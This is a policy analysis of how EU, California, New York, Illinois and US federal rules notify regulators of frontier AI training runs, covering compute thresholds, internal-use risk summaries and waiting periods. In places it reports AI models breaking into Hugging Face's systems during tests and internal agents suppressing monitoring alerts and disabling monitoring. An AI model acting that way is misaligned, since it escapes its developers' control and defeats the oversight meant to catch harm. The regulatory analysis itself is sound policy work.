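Google's concern about trade secrets is reasonable, and Article 78 of the Act addresses it by requiring the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Officials may ask only for data that they strictly need, must store it securely and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under a confidentiality agreement. These rules don't prevent a hack, but a notice with one compute figure in it would give a thief very little, while the framework and the model report are more sensitive.

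The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties. It can now:

- demand documents and information
- evaluate a model, and demand access to it for that purpose
- require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model
- fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

The percentage exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million. A company with €10 billion in turnover could therefore face a fine of up to €300 million, comparable to the cost of a large training run. The fines also apply to a company that fails to notify the Commission when required.

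The Act has no waiting period, so a developer may continue training after filing its notice. The Commission has no deadline for responding. Its powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model apply to models on the market. It could in principle order a developer to reduce a risk from a model still in training, but it would need evidence of a serious risk, which the notice doesn't provide.

### Whether the Act covers an unreleased model

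Lawyers disagree about how far these powers extend before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The Act also defines a provider, the company that owes the duties, as one that places a model on the market. A Chinese-language legal commentary, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), argues that the duties therefore presuppose a release. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the Act is product legislation and that there is no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing.

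The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce risk apply from the start of the large pretraining run until the model's retirement. The duty to notify has a firmer basis for applying before release than most of the other duties, because Article 52 refers to a condition that "will be met" and Recital 112 says notification is meant to anticipate a release. That wording would serve little purpose if no notification were due until the model was on the market.

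The Commission's argument is weaker for a model that the developer doesn't plan to release in Europe. According to the Commission's FAQ, internal use counts as placing a model on the market at least if it is essential to a product or service for customers in the EU, or if it affects the rights of people there. A model used only to help researchers in California design its successor might well meet neither condition. Its developer could argue that it owed no notice, even if the model was the most capable in the world. A developer that had not yet decided whether to release a model could argue the same, and the Commission would find it hard to disprove.

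### The first months of enforcement

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. No such list appears to exist, and the Commission does not seem to have published even a count of the notices it has received. Its July 30 press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), includes neither. Naming a model still in training could expose a company's plans, but publishing a yearly total of notices or a list of released models would not.

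No official source confirms that the Commission has designated any model under Article 52, so claims that it has are doubtful unless they cite a published decision. Some people are likely to confuse such a designation with the Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a very large search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). That decision has no bearing on whether the underlying models present systemic risk under the AI Act.

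The notification rules in Article 52 have not changed. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or later, but the official text, which marks the Omnibus's changes, shows none there.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first confirmed use of the new powers came on August 24, when the AI Office sent formal requests for information. More than 30 companies received them. Soares reports that the questions concerned security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. Companies whose models present systemic risk got additional questions. The AI Office must have had some idea of which companies those were, and it may well have learned this from the notices. If so, the notices had a modest effect on what the regulator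 did, by helping it decide which companies should get the additional questions.

By October, the AI Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. It did so because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient in its view, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a restriction on any model under these rules.

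The incidents also raised the question of whether OpenAI met its duty to report. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) quotes Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complaining that the EU learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. According to a headline on the news site Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the Act. Both could be true if the notice followed the post. OpenAI did not report an earlier escape, in May, in which its models interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged this and considers that the Act required a report. It is unclear whether the Commission can fine OpenAI for a failure that began before the Commission's powers took effect.

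These were incident reports, but they also matter for notification. Even if OpenAI had filed a perfect Article 52 notice for each model, the AI Office would have known how much compute the models used but not how OpenAI was isolating them during tests.

### Staff and critics

The best official figure for the AI Office's capacity comes from a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. In late July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit at 36 people. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Those 38 may be the unit's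 existing staff, since the New York Times still counted about 40 people in the unit at the end of September. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office.

Forty people could easily read every Article 52 notice, because there are few frontier developers and each notice is short. Checking the model reports and running independent tests takes far more work. Benifei thinks the Commission already has the legal powers it needs, but the AI Office lacks the money, expertise and political backing to use them quickly. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, has said enforcement is not at the level he would like.

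Safety advocates have similar complaints. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the information requests a necessary first step but not enough on their own. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company threatened with a market restriction can say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He wants regulators to specify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has dealt with a safety problem. That would give the AI Office a way to act on information it received during training.

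The Commission rejects the idea that its rules are too weak. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Asked that month about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. This fairly answers critics who think the Commission lacks powers over models on the market, but it answers concerns about models in training less well, because the Commission's legal reach there is disputed and the one filing the Act itself guarantees contains an estimate of compute.

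## US state reporting laws and federal review before release

California's law is almost the reverse of the EU's. A developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of the risks of using a powerful model inside the company, but it does not have to report that it has begun a large training run or how much compute the run will use. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The federal government has had no general reporting requirement for AI developers since January 2025, but since June 2026 it has asked to examine the most advanced models before release.

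### Who has to file in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by counting each stage separately, as it perhaps could have under the 2024 federal proposal.

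A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much compute. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties, including the risk summaries, apply only to large developers.

Revenue is a poor measure of who can afford a frontier training run. A new lab with $5 billion from investors and $50 million in sales could train a model well above the threshold without having to send the state any summaries. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish a short report when it released the model, but the law's penalty clause names only large developers.

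So a company's legal status can change on the first day of training, but no filing is due then or when the run passes 10^26 operations. A filing requirement would have been easy to add, because a company has to know its compute plans to know whether the law covers it. The California Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that they are covered. Definitions that make this clear in advance would make it easier to later require a notice at the start of training.

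The reports the law does require go partly to the public and partly to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency.

| Document | Who owes it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Reviewed yearly, with material changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers, with risk assessments from large ones | At or before release | The public |
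| Summary of risk assessments from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Cal OES |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES |
| Warning of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

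### The internal-use summaries

The summaries are the closest thing in US law to notice before release, because they can cover a model that only the developer's staff have used. Cal OES could therefore learn of a dangerous ability before customers know the model exists. The transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available for outsiders to use, and giving it to an outside tester does not count.

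Whether it does depends mostly on the developer. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. If a developer has promised in its framework to assess every model before staff use it widely, skipping an assessment would break the law. But the duty to file covers "any assessment" the developer makes, and the law does not set a point in training by which it must make one.

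Under the quarterly schedule, a developer can also announce a model before its next summary is due. Anthropic gave staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7. If a developer with those dates had filed its last summary on February 23, the next would have been due on May 23, more than six weeks after the announcement. A developer whose quarterly date fell on March 1 could have told the state about the model five weeks before the announcement.

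The law does not define "internal use," as Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) points out. That blog suggests the phrase may refer to updates or modifications to a model. The more natural reading is staff using the model for their work, but it is less clear whether the phrase also covers a checkpoint that generates training data or attempts hacking tasks in a test environment. The answer could matter a good deal, because OpenAI's models were in a test environment when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

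A company could also use the definition of a frontier model to argue for delaying its first summary. Read literally, the definition does not yet cover a checkpoint that has used 8 × 10^25 operations, even if staff are already using it and the developer plans to triple its compute. A court might reject that reading, because the law treats a company as a frontier developer as soon as it has "initiated the training".

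The summaries also concern only very large harms. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
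- escaped the control of its developer or user

A developer that judged its model could cause at most $300 million in damage would not have to tell Cal OES. That limit may be sensible for emergency planning, but it is less suitable for early warning. If a model caused moderate harm, both the developer and the state would want to know how much worse the next one could be.

The law doesn't list what a summary must contain. An incident report, by contrast, must include at least the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description of it and whether it involved internal use. Cal OES's portal page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, accepts both summaries and incident reports but adds no questions to the statute's single sentence about summaries. So one company might send test results and an account of what its staff disagreed about, while another sends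 only a paragraph of reassurance.

### What Cal OES does with the summaries

Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send, but the law does not require it to review the summaries or respond to them. SB 53 also gives it no power to halt training or require more tests. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that files nothing, breaks its own framework or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold.

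Sharing the summaries may be difficult too. The law expressly lets Cal OES or the attorney general send incident reports and employees' reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but this provision does not mention the summaries. Cal OES may have other authority to share them, but without an express power, a careful official might hesitate to send one to federal testers, who could probably make the best use of it.

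The law exempts the summaries from public-records requests and requires Cal OES to limit access to staff who need to see them. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their internal-use assessments. According to a California Assembly bill analysis, amendments replaced this with confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The case for secrecy is good, because a frank assessment of how a model might escape its controls could help an attacker. But a yearly count, like the one the merger agencies publish, would reveal nothing sensitive.

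Little is publicly known about the people who read the summaries. The portal belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Cal OES has hired at least one researcher with relevant experience, Michael Chen, who contributed to a major study of the law while at Oxford. The number of filings should be manageable. If a dozen large developers each filed four times a year, Cal OES would receive 48 summaries, less than one a week.

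There seems to be no public account of what developers' first-year summaries contained. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, but the report does not have to cover the summaries. Outsiders may therefore still not learn what is in the summaries, the only filings that could work as early notice.

Commentators disagree about how much these filings will achieve. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a "continuous feedback loop". Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that reporting could become an administrative formality, with companies filing every quarter even if nothing has changed, unless Cal OES analyses the information and shares it usefully. Reason's concern is better founded,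 because a feedback loop needs somebody to respond and the law doesn't require anyone to respond to a summary. Short statements that nothing has changed are a smaller problem, and they can be useful for comparison when a later statement differs.

SB 53 also has a reporting channel that does not depend on the company's schedule. Employees who manage the risk of critical incidents can report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and the company may not punish them for it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers risks from developing a model, so these employees could report during a training run. The late amendments removed this protection for contractors.

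### Incidents that fell outside the law

In the first serious test of SB 53, California officials said that OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said Newsom should have kept the broader one.

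The definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the officials' answer. An incident qualifies if a catastrophic risk has caused harm, or if a developer's loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights has killed or injured someone. It also qualifies if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A break-in that physically harmed nobody and cost far less than $1 billion could be alarming without meeting the definition.

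Under the same wording, if a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until it had led to death, injury or a catastrophe. Yet protecting the weights is one of the main things a government could do with early information. For employees' reports, the law uses a wider definition that also covers property damage from such a theft, which the state could adopt more generally.

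California responded to the Hugging Face hack by suing OpenAI on November 16, 2026, according to Boone's Associated Press report, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company is a public nuisance and misled people about safety. He wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

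The complaint also refers to OpenAI's report in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is closer to the purpose of the summaries. A developer's framework has to cover the risk that models get around oversight during internal use, so its assessments should look for such behavior. The law would have worked as intended if Cal OES had received a summary describing the weakness before October, but outsiders can't check whether that happened because the summaries are confidential.

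### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large frontier developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A developer will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. With registration, officials should at least know which companies to expect reports from and notice when one doesn't report.

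Illinois's law, SB 315, starts at the same time, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had tried and failed to add this requirement to the California and New York laws. An auditor could check whether a company carried out the assessments it promised, which a state official reading a summary cannot easily do. But a yearly audit may examine a training run that ended many months earlier.

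These laws could affect developers well beyond the three states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. OpenAI has endorsed using the shared approach as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". But KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that some state AI laws may face legal challenges or federal preemption (being overridden by federal law) under an executive order or the White House's national policy framework.

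### Assessments of the California approach

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that tends to favour light regulation, gave the three laws qualified support in October. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The pace of change is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but not against requiring developers to report when a training run starts and ends, since those facts will still be meaningful after the tests have changed.

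Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, thinks a national law should require more than transparency. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), ARI acknowledged that SB 53 makes developers legally accountable to their own commitments. But a developer that has promised little can keep its promises and still take large risks.

The most detailed work on implementation is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer. It is named after an approach proposed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. On this view, companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the state should let them design their own safety practices, require them to disclose the evidence and then check their claims. The evidence would also help legislators decide what to regulate next.

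Carnegie's study treats the early choices as especially important because later practice will build on them. These choices include which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure it receives reports of enough serious incidents, and prepare for "recursive self-improvement", in which AI fully automates AI research and each model helps build a better one.

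SB 53 relies on companies' internal-use summaries but provides little means of verifying them. It gives Cal OES no right to test a model, inspect a company's records or demand the full assessment behind a summary. The attorney general can punish a materially misleading statement, but must first learn that it was misleading, perhaps from an employee or after an accident rather than through a routine check.

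### California's November proposals

A week after the Carnegie study, California released recommendations that would fill much of this gap. Governor Newsom had asked for them in the autumn after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents. A state agency developed them with four outside experts and Cal OES. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment".

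A rule requiring independent verification during training would almost have to include notice at or before the start, because a verifier cannot check a training run without knowing that it is taking place. The verifier could also test a checkpoint directly instead of relying on the developer's summary. The usefulness of its findings to the state would depend largely on whether it had to report a problem to the state promptly, or only tell the developer and mention it in a later report.

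The proposals would also let the state act on the information. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story, reports that officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Developers would have to show in advance that they could shut their models down. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would drop from 15 days to 48 hours, and protection for employees who report risks would extend to contractors and former employees.

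To make auditors more independent, the experts also recommend that California license them and consider assigning them to companies itself. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a more lenient one next time. Rif Saurous of METR, which audits AI developers, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". The recommendations seem well worth adopting, although there may be few qualified auditors to assign, and some of them will have worked for the companies they are checking.

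None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7, when they return to Sacramento. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". That promise does not cover verification during training. Anthropic welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation.

A proposed California ballot measure would have gone further by requiring companies to notify a new seven-member commission before expanding an AI system's capabilities, according to the California Attorney General's official summary from February, *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026). This would be advance notice, but the trigger looks unworkable unless the measure defined it narrowly. Developers expand their models' capabilities almost every day during training, and they often cannot tell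 beforehand which changes will do so.

### The federal review

At the federal level, by contrast, an executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

The government's actions that month looked less voluntary. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies can supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. In October, Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, described the voluntary scheme as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

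The public knows mostly the framework's outline. In early November, The Information reported that the administration had refused to explain further (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell which models the government wants to see, which abilities worry it, what test result would lead it to object, or how a company could challenge an objection.

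The administration defends a voluntary scheme largely on grounds of speed and innovation, and it had already rejected President Biden's order as a step towards onerous regulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise attributes the administration's opposition to state AI laws to its concern that overregulation would discourage AI development. A voluntary scheme can begin without a vote in Congress, and officials can change their tests whenever models change. Companies may also tell testers more if they do not fear that every disclosure will lead to a penalty.

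There are also fair reasons to keep some of the framework secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and an attacker could learn which abilities the government feared most. These reasons apply to the contents of the tests, but they do little to justify hiding which models qualify, who makes the decision or how long it should take.

Critics mainly object that a company can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request from a government that has recently forced a competitor to withdraw its products. The result can work like a licence without the usual protections, such as a written standard and a right of appeal. Officials could treat two similar models differently, and nobody could show it. Newsom makes the opposite criticism, that the administration leaves AI regulation "up to the companies themselves". Both criticisms can be right, because officials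 with discretion may be strict with one company and ask almost nothing of another.

The framework has a simpler weakness as a source of early information, because it counts back from release. If GPT-6 Astra's release date of September 3 is right, a full 30 days of access would have started on August 4. Three days later, OpenAI concluded that the model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, so federal testers could have been working at a very useful time. But they would have missed about seven months of development. A company that planned to keep a model for its own staff would have no release date to count back from.

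The Anthropic case also suggests how late information can harm customers. Commerce acted when customers were already using the models, so those customers lost a service they may have built into their own products. If officials had raised the same concern during training, Anthropic might have been able to address it before anyone depended on the models. What the department knew beforehand is not public, so it may have had early warning and not acted on it.

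### Staff for the review

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has pointed out that a federal review is binding only to the extent that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has the staff to carry it out. CAISI needs people who can draw out a model's hidden abilities, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly the work adds up. Suppose that five developers each release a model every two months, and that each model gets a 30-day review. That makes 30 reviews a year, with an average of

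30 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.5

in progress at any time. If each needs eight testers, CAISI needs about 20 people who do nothing else. With ten, it would have to skip half of the models or examine each one half as thoroughly. Developers also tend to release models close together, since each wants to answer its competitors, so five reviews might start in the same week and require 40 testers.

Notice of training would let CAISI reserve testers before such a rush, even if the notice contained nothing about risk. The voluntary framework could include this notice without a new law, because a developer willing to hand over a model should also be willing to tell CAISI when to expect it.

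### Disclosing AI's part in building AI

Some proposals would have developers disclose information even earlier, while they are still doing the research for their next model. In October 2026, ARI published a plan for developers to disclose how large a role AI plays in building new models. California's November recommendations would require developers to disclose the computing resources they use to automate AI development, and would let the state limit that use.

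Asking about automated research is useful because it could shorten every other timetable. If AI agents cut the time between models from eight months to three, a quarterly summary might arrive only once per model, and a 30-day review would take up a third of that time. A regulator that anticipated this change could ask for more frequent reports before it needed them.

An advantage of California's measure is that a developer can calculate it. If a company has 100,000 chips and uses 20,000 of them to run agents that design and test new models, the share is 20%, and a rise to 40% the next quarter would be easy to notice. But like OpenAI's count of agent-workdays, this figure would not show how much of the research the agents were responsible for.

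A rule on automated AI development would be more informative if it counted only agents that choose or run experiments without a person approving each step. Almost every engineer at these companies now uses an AI coding tool, so counting all of that use would put nearly every company near the maximum from the start.

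## When notice arrives and which training runs it covers

The AI regimes in the last three sections count from different starting points, so they are easiest to compare by following one hypothetical training run through all of them. A developer decides on April 20 to train a model and starts on May 1, using the 100,000-chip cluster from earlier examples. The cluster runs at 40% of its theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so the run passes 10^25 FLOP late on May 3 and 10^26 around May 30. Pretraining ends on August 1 at about 3.2 × 10^26. After a month of post-training, staff start using the model on September 1, and the developer releases it in the United States and the EU on November 1.

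| Regime | What arrives first, and when | State of the run by then | What the regulator could still influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice of the run, due by May 4 | Pretraining is three days old | Security, testing plans and nearly everything later |
| 2024 US proposal | Notice on July 15, answers to questions by August 14 | Pretraining is about 80% complete on July 15 and over by August 14 | The conditions for internal use, and the release |
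| California's SB 53 | Summary of internal-use risks, between September 1 and November 30 | Staff are using the model, and customers may be too | The state's own emergency planning |
| Federal review before release | Access to the model, on October 2 at the earliest | Staff have used the model for a month | Safeguards, and who gets the model at release |

The EU is notified first, by more than two months. On May 4 there is hardly a model to steal, and the AI Office could still ask about security, agree on tests for the end of pretraining and reserve people to run them. But the notice contains little more than an estimate of compute, so these steps depend on officials following up. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models before release, though lawyers disagree about how far its new powers reach. If the developer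 has signed the Code of Practice, its full report on the model may not arrive until November 1, six months after the notice.

The American proposal does badly here mostly because the developer happened to decide on April 20, five days after a notice was due. If it had decided on April 14, the six-month planning window in the Federal Register text would have put the run in the next day's notice, 16 days before the run began. Instead, the report comes three months later. Even if the Commerce Department sent its questions at once, it would get answers on August 14, only 18 days before staff get the model, and it would have no power to set conditions on their use.

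In California, the date depends on the developer's filing schedule. The table assumes that the developer assesses the model when staff get it and files every three months. If the filing date is equally likely to fall on any day of the quarter, the chance that the state receives the summary after the public release is about one in three. The federal testers also come late, but they get the model itself. Thirty days may be long enough to find a weak safeguard and have the developer fix it, but it is too short to repeat three months of pretraining.

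### What should make a filing due

When reports are due on fixed calendar dates, officials can easily spot a missing one and plan their work around the schedule. But the dates are not tied to events in the training run, so scheduled reports work better as a check on other filings than as the main source of warning.

Compute milestones follow the run more closely, and a developer can automate the filings, but spacing them well is harder. Filing at every doubling of compute would leave a long gap at the end of the run, just as testing at every doubling does. Equal steps, such as every quarter of the planned total, would avoid that gap, but most filings would report only that the run was on schedule. Milestones are most useful for catching a run that exceeds a threshold it was supposed to stay below.

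Capability results are more relevant to a regulator's decisions, although tests of unfinished models can miss a good deal. Requiring notice at a fixed test score would avoid the problems of a growth ratio like the one in the EcoHealth grant. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing large training runs, would instead have the developer forecast a range of test scores for each of several checkpoints before training starts. Suppose the developer forecast that the mid-June checkpoint would solve 20–35% of a set of hacking tasks, and it solved 50%. A law could require the developer to report that result within days. The Future of Life Institute wanted the 2024 rule to include a duty to report unforeseen capabilities, but its proposal did not define "unforeseen" in this way.

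A developer could defeat this by forecasting a range of 5–90%. *Certified Safe* relies on two penalties to discourage that. A developer that forecasts high scores has to pay for stronger safeguards, and one that forecasts low scores risks a pause in training if the model exceeds them. Both penalties require a regulator that can impose safeguards or stop a run. If the developer only had to give notice, a wide range would carry no penalty, and the regulator could do little except reject forecasts too vague to be proved wrong.

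Changes of plan deserve more attention. The European Commission's official text of Article 52 contains no general duty to update a notice. If the developer decided in July to double the length of pretraining, it would not have to file again, because the AI Office would already know that the model was above 10^25 FLOP. The same is true if it gave staff access a month early. A developer knows about such changes immediately, since somebody has to approve the extra chips or the new accounts, and they are much easier to define than a dangerous capability. A law requiring updates would need to exempt small changes, perhaps those below 25% of planned compute or two weeks in a date, or developers would have to report every hardware fault.

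The best arrangement is probably a notice before the run starts, followed by updates when plans change or a test result falls outside its forecast range, with a short quarterly confirmation as a backstop. This would produce few filings. If a dozen developers each trained two large models a year and filed four times for each model, the regulator would receive 96 filings a year, or about two a week.

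### Approval and waiting periods

Some proposals would require more than notice. Belfield suggests that developers might eventually have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, before a frontier run. Nuclear plant operators already have to make one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, describes a 2024 plan from the Center for AI Policy under which developers would register smaller models in advance but need a permit for the largest.

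*Certified Safe* describes such a permit in detail, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft. A developer planning a run above 10^26 FLOP would apply for authorisation by submitting the model's design, its training data, a timetable, the forecast scores and a description of its safety measures. A board of officials and independent experts would usually decide on the application. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on what the finished model had to demonstrate before release.

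American commercial flying had only two deaths between 2010 and the proposal's publication, with more than ten million flights a year. But the FAA has decades of experience of what makes aircraft crash and can write requirements accordingly. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet has a comparable list for AI models. The problem is worse before training, because the board would be judging a forecast, and forecasts of individual test scores are often far off.

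A waiting period is milder than a permit, and it would give developers the same reason to file on time as merging companies have. If the law required a 30-day wait and the developer filed on April 20, the run could start on May 20, 19 days later than planned. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips would cost $4.8 million a day, or about $91 million over the 19 days. The real loss should be smaller, since the developer could use the chips for experiments while it waited. It could also avoid the delay by making its decision three weeks sooner.

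A short wait could also become a long one. The 1938 law that first required American drug companies to show that new drugs were safe gave officials 60 days to object. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. That may have been right for drugs, but 180 days is almost twice as long as all of pretraining in the invented run.

The most convincing reason to make developers wait before training is security. *Certified Safe* calls for oversight from early development, largely to prevent theft and secret use. It accepts that a new regulatory system might begin with approval before release and add approval before training later, when models become more attractive to thieves. Officials can inspect locks, networks and staff vetting without knowing what the model will be able to do, so a wait limited to those checks would avoid most of the forecasting problem.

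For questions about the model's abilities, a wait just before internal use makes more sense, because by then there is a model to test. If the developer filed on August 1, a 30-day wait would end on August 31 and delay nothing, but officials would be testing an outdated version because the developer would be changing the model throughout August. A week's wait with a nearly finished version would be better, if officials had been preparing their tests since May. Anthropic's 24-hour review before it gave staff Claude Mythos Preview suggests that a short pause is practical, although one day is probably too short for outsiders.

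Any of these rules would need a way to find unreported runs. Belfield describes a method in which auditors send cryptographic challenges to random chips in large data centres. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported run. The check doesn't reveal to the auditor what the chip is computing. Governments could also stop developers that refuse oversight from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips.

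### Whether compute still tracks capability

Proposed compute thresholds have differed by a factor of a thousand. Among the proposals that Pistillo and colleagues collected, one would have temporarily banned training above 10^24 FLOP, while RAND's president told a Senate committee in 2023 that developers should report runs above 10^27. The invented run uses about 300 times as much compute as the ban would have allowed, but it falls below the reporting threshold, so its developer would never have to report it.

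A bigger problem is that any such number may measure the wrong thing. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that nearly every major AI law was based on the assumption that new capabilities came mainly from larger pretraining runs, just as this was ceasing to be true. Several companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large runs. Training text was also limited. The world had an estimated 300 trillion tokens, and leading models were already trained on about 15 trillion. Meanwhile, models that reason at length before answering were still improving.

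The prediction about pretraining now looks wrong. OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026 than in earlier years, whatever the reason. Caputo noted at the time that people disagreed about whether pretraining had stalled. The legal argument does not depend on a stall, however, because it requires only that capability can also rise a great deal in ways the thresholds measure poorly or not at all.

Reinforcement learning and other improvements after pretraining can make a model more capable than its pretraining compute suggests. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that such methods can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. On that basis, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the top of that range is well above the American threshold. A law that adds up compute from all stages of training will include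 reinforcement learning, but it will count every FLOP equally, regardless of how much it improves the model.

Inference-time computation, which a model uses while answering, does not count towards any of these thresholds. The developer in the example could let its model run ten times as long on each question in December as it did in November. The model might then solve much harder problems, but its training total would not change.

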